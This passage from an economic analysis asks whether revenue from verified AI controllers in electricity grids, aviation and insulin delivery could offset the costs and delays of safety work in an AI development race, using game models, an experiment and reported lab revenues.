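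Gan's model deliberately leaves customer income out of the labs' payoff to isolate the incentive to develop faster, so a niche market cannot change the labs' behaviour in the model. That incentive comes mostly from the commercial prize for arriving early, and when one lab holds back, the others slow down less than it does. This weakens a unilateral foothold strategy, because a company that sold only verified systems would bear the full delay but gain only part of the safety benefit.

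Dalrymple's agreement would be easier to sustain on Gan's timetable, in which the common rule adds 51 months (4.25 years). By Dalrymple's formula, earning nothing for that long would forfeit about 20% of total value, so restraint would be stable even at a 25% probability of catastrophe, Gan's lower case. The comparison is rough because Gan's slower labs continue to do research and serve customers.

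Players may not be as patient as these calculations suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simulated AI race in which they chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. It compared the effects of the risk itself, people's attitudes to risk and their position in the race, and found that being behind drove them to take the riskier option. A company that earned a modest income from a niche while its rival pulled further ahead every year would be in that position. However, the experiment was idealised, and a company's board has more time and more advisers than a study participant.

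*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents some evidence that real competitors behave this way. It argues that American and Chinese developers are choosing to keep the alignment tax low, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as an example. The closures are consistent with the argument, but companies also reorganise for other reasons.

### What the three markets might earn

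Nobody publishes revenue from verified learned controllers, because no company is publicly known to have sold one in these markets. The estimates below therefore use invented numbers, which are meant to be generous. The grid row starts from the 1% saving on Britain's balancing costs.

| Market | Assumption | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grids | 20 grids the size of Britain's each save £70 million, and the supplier keeps a quarter | $455 million |
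| Aviation | 1,500 new aircraft a year, at $200,000 each | $300 million |
| Insulin delivery | 2 million patients, at $150 a year each | $300 million |
| Total | | About $1.06 billion |

The reported revenue figures for the leading AI companies are also uncertain. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) had given a much lower figure weeks before. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cited one source for sales up to the end of July. All these figures are unaudited. They also project recent sales over a full year, so they can overstate what a company eventually earns.

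Taken at face value, the two companies' revenue figures total about $135 billion a year, and the three niche markets would equal 0.8% of that. Dalrymple's 5% would be nearly $7 billion, and his hoped-for 16.9% about $23 billion. In the simplified game, an $\alpha_0$ of 0.8% extends the longest restriction players would accept by about two months, from 13.3 years to 13.5.

Ammann's estimate of hundreds of millions of pounds a year for mature uses does little to change this. Even if each of the three sectors reached £900 million a year and the suppliers kept all of it, they would earn about $3.5 billion, or 2.6% of the two companies' revenue.

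Revenue is an imperfect measure of $\alpha_0$, which Dalrymple defined as a share of net profit. Measured by profit, a niche supplier with low costs could compare better with companies that spend heavily on computing. But $\alpha_0$ is also a share of what unconstrained AI could earn in future, which its developers expect to be far more than $135 billion, and two companies are only part of the industry.

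The comparison is also unfair to Dalrymple because his safe players may use powerful AI for any task, as long as a system with guarantees contains it. They could sell verified software, chip designs and scientific models, not only controllers for three regulated industries. If $\alpha_0$ ever reached 17%, most of it would have to come from general AI contained in this way.

### Which costs the money could cover

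Niche income is best suited to paying the development tax. A supplier that put a fifth of the $1.06 billion into research would spend about £160 million a year, more than two and a half times ARIA's whole budget for Safeguarded AI. That would pay for modelling languages, proof-checkers and specification libraries, which many customers can share with little extra spending as sales grow. AI is also making proofs much cheaper, so the same money would buy more.

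The development tax is harder for a leading AI laboratory to cover. If a laboratory spent a hypothetical $10 billion on a new model, Leike's rough estimate of 5% to 20% for the first InstructGPT would put the tax at $500 million to $2 billion. All the revenue from the three markets might pay for one such model if the suppliers had no costs of their own.

The performance tax grows with sales, so a fixed income from the niche will soon fail to cover it. If a laboratory with $65 billion of revenue spends half of it on computing and its safer model needs 10% more computing, the extra would cost $3.25 billion a year, three times the niche's revenue. If the safer model were slower or less capable, a resulting 2% loss of sales would alone cost $1.3 billion.

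Niche income is least useful for offsetting the delay that safety work causes. *To regulate or not* (2019) separates delay from expense in a race model where safe developers pay a cost $c$ at each step, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move $s$ times as fast. Niche income can cover $c$, but it can't make up for the slower pace, because a developer who finishes second loses the prize. If $s$ is 1.5, an unsafe developer completes 30 steps in the time a safe one takes to complete 20.

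Spending could shorten some delays, such as by paying several teams to build models and proofs at once, but it can't make the FDA or an aviation authority decide sooner. The fast AI progress that led ARIA to change course could shorten $T$, since the tools for building defences would be ready earlier. But it could also make mainstream AI dangerous earlier, before anyone had reached the agreement that Ammann no longer counts on. Without that agreement, there is no fixed period of mutual restriction for niche income to offset.

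In the game, the player who earns $\alpha_0$ also gives up mainstream AI, but in the market these would usually be different companies. A start-up that made $300 million from insulin controllers would have no reason to pay for OpenAI's safety work, and OpenAI would gain nothing by slowing down to let the start-up grow. A laboratory that owned the niche business could move the money internally, but $1.06 billion is only 1.6% of Anthropic's reported revenue, too little to change a decision about when to release its main model.

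Verified containment of general AI could offset the performance tax in a way that controllers can't. If proofs about what an agent can reach persuaded banks or hospitals to buy general AI they would otherwise refuse, the extra income would grow with the laboratory's sales, as the tax does. A 2% increase in the two companies' revenue would be worth $2.7 billion a year, more than twice the estimate for all three regulated markets.
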